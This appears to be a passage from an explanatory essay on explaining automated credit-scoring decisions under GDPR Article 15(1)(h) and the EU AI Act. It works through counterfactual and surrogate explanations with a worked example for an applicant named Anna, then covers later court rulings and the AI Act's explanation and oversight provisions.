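A complete decomposition describes what the model actually does, but most would be far too long for CK. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, found 10,000 pieces in a small language model. The judgment rules out complex formulas, but a credit score that is the sum of five readable terms might be both complete and concise enough.

A surrogate is concise, but it describes its own procedure rather than that of the model it imitates. The words "actually applied" don't seem to refer to the steps inside the model, because the judges were willing to accept an explanation based on changed data, which describes no such steps. If the words did refer to those steps, high fidelity wouldn't be enough and the explanation would have to be mechanistically faithful. The judges may have meant that an explanation can leave out a great deal, provided that what remains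 is true of the model that made the decision. A company could then use a surrogate to find likely reasons, but would have to check each of them on the model itself. This is an inference, because the judgment does not discuss surrogates.

An explanation based on changed data is a counterfactual explanation. It needs neither a surrogate nor a division into parts, because the company runs its real model again with altered data. A common version looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision:

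minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ c

Here x is the person's data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model, c is the score needed to pass, and d measures how different x′ is from x. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, calls this a good method. It refers to a 2018 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell on explanations "without opening the black box".

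### A sufficient explanation for one applicant

Suppose Anna, who is 23, applies for the same contract. The credit agency's model starts everyone at 80 points. It subtracts 10 from people under 25, 15 for an unpaid bill and 10 for a move within the past year. It subtracts another 15 from people with both an unpaid bill and a recent move. The operator refuses anyone with fewer than 50 points. Anna has one unpaid bill on record and moved eight months ago.

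| Anna's data | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 80 − 10 − 15 − 10 − 15 | 30 | Refused |
| Without the unpaid bill | 80 − 10 − 10 | 60 | Accepted |
| Without the recent move | 80 − 10 − 15 | 55 | Accepted |
| Aged 25 or over | 80 − 15 − 10 − 15 | 40 | Refused |

The agency could write to her:

> Your score was 30, and the operator requires 50. We used three facts about you, each of which lowered your score: you are 23, you have one unpaid bill, and you moved eight months ago. An unpaid bill counts twice as much for people who have moved within the past year. Without the bill you would have scored 60, and without the move 55, so either change alone would have been enough for you to pass. If you had been 25, you would have scored 40, which is still too low. If nothing else changes, you will pass in four months, when the move stops counting. If any of these facts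 is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of our staff to review it.

This explanation would probably meet the CJEU's standard. It tells Anna which data the agency used and how, and she can check every number by asking the agency to run the model again. It would also let her object to the use of her age, even though her age did not decide the outcome.

An explanation that gave only the smallest change Anna needed to pass could have hidden other factors, as Sullivan warned about counterfactual explanations. If the agency had told her only that she would have passed without the recent move, she would not have learned that it had used her age or the unpaid bill.

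A surrogate could mislead her more seriously. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 applicants have an unpaid bill, and 20 of those have also moved recently. The model refuses only those 20. The rule "refuse anyone with an unpaid bill" agrees with the model on 960 applicants, including all 20 it refused, so the agency could check the rule against every refusal and find no disagreement. Yet the model never refuses anyone for an unpaid bill alone. If the agency had confused Anna with someone who had moved, she could find the mistake by using her separate right under Article 15 to ask for her data. But the surrogate's explanation would give her no reason to think that the mistake mattered.

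Anna's letter is easy to write because the model has only three inputs. With 300 inputs, the agency could still run the model on altered data, but it could not report every combination. It would have to choose what to report, and it might prefer to mention unpaid bills rather than age. An authority with access to the full model could check whether the selection was fair. Under the judgment, though, companies must hand over protected material only when they claim the explanation requires it. Arthur Cox suggests that companies prepare simple explanations, partly to avoid disclosing technical information such as algorithms. If they succeed, perhaps nobody outside the company will compare the explanation with the model.

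### Later rulings

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the judgment within two weeks of it. In April 2025 a German regional court read Article 15(1)(h) as requiring more. According to the published summary of LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a credit agency must explain which data affect the score, how, and with what weight. General information about the basis of the calculation is not enough, and trade secrecy is no defence. Anna's letter would probably pass this test too, because it gives her score with and without each fact.

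In another Austrian case, a credit agency denied making automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court disagreed because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores when deciding on contracts.

In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court repeated that the right applies only when an automated decision has actually been made and has legal or similarly serious effects; the mere possibility of harm is not enough (VwGH, 2026). CK would qualify because the operator refused her, but someone who only wants to know how a credit agency rates them before applying for anything apparently would not.

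### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act creates its own right to an explanation and separately requires that human oversight be possible. Both rules concern high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must provide | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
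| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The company supplying the system | A system that people can oversee effectively | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |

Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions people make with a system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right.

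*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, says it is unclear how far that last condition excludes cases covered by the GDPR. It advises companies to answer under both laws if in doubt. It also recommends explaining how much each criterion counted, how far the system contributed to the decision, and whether a person could have corrected it. For a phone contract, it says the duty to explain would probably fall on the credit agency that calculated the score.

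A simplification could more easily satisfy Article 86, which refers to the "main elements" of a decision and does not contain the words "actually applied". The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the CJEU's interpretation of "meaningful" should apply to Article 86 too. It wants official guidelines to require explanations good enough for people to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it.

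*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) complicates the start date in the table. The EU adopted it in July 2026, after a Commission proposal the previous November, to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, the amended Act applies only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Read literally, this means that Anna could not yet use Article 86 against an agency with an existing scoring system, and might never be able to if the agency never changed the design significantly. She could still use the GDPR. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR too,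 but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), governments had postponed a vote on it in June because they disagreed about its content.

*Article 14* covers the people who oversee a system, not those affected by its decisions. Suppliers must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. For AI in regulated products, this duty starts in August 2028. Under *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, organisations that use a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

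The law does not prescribe a method of explanation for overseers, and mentions only "the interpretation tools and methods available". Anna's letter would be of limited use to them because it explains one refusal, and they need to know which kinds of applicant the model treats wrongly. A readable decomposition might show them that, as the pneumonia model's curves did for doctors. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a model's workings stayed closer to its mistaken price, so a tool that helps overseers interpret a score could also make them less likely to question it.
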